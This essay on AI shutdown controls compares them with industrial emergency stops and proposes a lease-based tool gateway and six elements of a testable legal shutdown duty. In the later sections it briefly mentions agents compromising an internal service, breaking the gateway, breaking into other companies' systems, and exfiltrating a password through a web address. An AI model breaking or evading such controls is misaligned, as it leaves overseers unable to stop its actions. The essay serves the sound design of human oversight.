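Milder measures can also fail to prevent harm. Throttling limits how often a system acts, but not how much damage each action does. If Knight Capital had throttled its router to 1% of its speed, the router would still have made about 40,000 unwanted trades in 45 minutes.

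Falling back to an older model requires preparation. The older model needs chips, which may be busy running the model being shut down, and customers need to have tested their software with it. It may also have the same fault, just as several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. A fallback therefore works best when the problem is specific to the newer version.

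A longer list of options also gives responders more to argue about during an emergency. A machine's designer avoids this by choosing between stop categories 0 and 1 before anyone uses the machine. An AI company could likewise choose its response to each type of alert in advance. For one type, it might throttle the model at once, disable its tools after 30 minutes and end inference after an hour, unless someone has found the cause by then. Its customers could prepare for each step. TechTarget, a trade publication, already advises heads of corporate IT to consider such interventions in their contracts with AI suppliers, whether or not the bill passes.

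### Taking away the means of acting

The closest equivalent of the lathe's emergency stop would cut the connection between the model and whatever acts on its output. The model's processes would keep running, as the lathe's controller does after an emergency stop.

For the wholesaler's agent, that connection is the harness and its bank credential. An engineer could build a stop there in the following way:

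1. The agent never holds the bank's credential. A small separate program, a tool gateway, holds it and makes the payments.
2. Network rules block every other route from the agent to the outside world.
3. The tool gateway works only under a lease that expires after a few minutes.
4. To stop the agent, someone refuses to renew the lease.

This arrangement has much of what makes the lathe's stop dependable. All the agent's actions depend on one supply, the tool gateway. Payments the gateway has already sent either go through or fail within a limited time, and the wholesaler can check the result in the bank's records, which don't depend on the agent's reports. The agent stays stopped because it can't renew its own lease. The stop works even if the model misbehaves and no one understands what it was trying to do.

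As with OpenAI's September pause on inference with tool use, investigators can still question the model. The provider's other customers also keep their service.

The duty to stop would then fall on whoever holds the credentials. The wholesaler holds them for its own agent, so a law addressed only to the model's developer would miss the party that can stop the agent most effectively. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer because it gives the people who use the system the ability to stop it, but it covers only high-risk uses.

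An important limit of this argument is that a model can produce harmful text without using tools. The US government acted against Fable 5 because the model could identify software vulnerabilities, and a person can read about a vulnerability and exploit it. Preventing this kind of harm requires blocking the reply itself, by refusing access or ending inference.

The cut may also fail to stop arrangements the agent has already made with other companies, such as a standing order at the bank, just as cutting a machine's power can leave pressure in a hydraulic accumulator. A mechanic can find the accumulator by looking at the machine, but the wholesaler would need a complete record of what its agent had set up. The tool gateway could keep that record if every action went through it.

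Finally, the tool gateway is software, and an agent might break it. OpenAI's agents compromised an internal software service in July. A safety relay is hard to attack because it responds only to whether a current is flowing, while the tool gateway has to read requests written by the model. Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping the gateway small and accepting only a few fixed kinds of request. They also have to treat reading as an action, because an agent allowed only to open web pages can still send out a password by putting it in a web address.

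What responders should shut off first depends on the hazard. If a model's agents are breaking into other companies' systems, responders should start by revoking the agents' credentials and cutting off their network access. If people are using the model's answers to build a weapon, responders should start by blocking access to the model.

### What a checkable duty would have to name

An inspector can test the button on a press because the rules specify what has to stop and what may restart it. A shutdown duty for AI would be similarly testable if it named six things. In the 11 p.m. example, they might look like this:

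1. **Scope.** The duty names the model and includes every checkpoint and fine-tuned version that the developer or its partners can run. It also names the organisations that have to act, including the cloud companies and any customers whose agents are part of the danger. The developer can comply quickly only if it already has a list of every place where the weights are loaded or stored.

2. **What is cut.** The order specifies access, inference, pending jobs, training or tool use, in any combination. If it covers pending jobs, the developer cancels the recruitment batch. If it covers tool use, the wholesaler suspends the agent's bank credential. "Shut down" would need a definition in these terms.

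3. **Deadline.** Each cut has its own time limit, counted from the moment the order arrives. The developer might get 15 minutes to close its gateways and an hour to end inference at the cloud companies. These limits would affect how companies build their systems. If an agent's tokens last an hour, for example, nobody can promise to end its tool use in ten minutes unless the outside services can reject tokens early.

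4. **Evidence.** The developer supplies request counts from the gateways, the orchestrators' target numbers and the records of running processes. Each cloud company reports separately. An inspector sends test requests by every known route and confirms that they fail, then compares the developer's list with the computers at a few sites chosen at random. The checks continue for as long as the order does. Drills, which the British amendment would have required, show in advance whether all this works.

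5. **Permitted remainder.** The duty states what may continue. This would normally include storing the weights and logs, running an older model for the hospital, and arranging refunds. It should also allow investigators to run the model on isolated computers. Otherwise, an order to stop inference could prevent the developer from finding the fault or testing a repair.

6. **Authority to restart.** The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company challenge an order, but it doesn't name anyone who can lift one after the danger has passed, or the conditions for doing so. A checkable duty would name that official and require a technical barrier, so that an engineer on the night shift couldn't restart the model by raising the number of replicas. As on the press, the reset should only permit a restart, not cause one.
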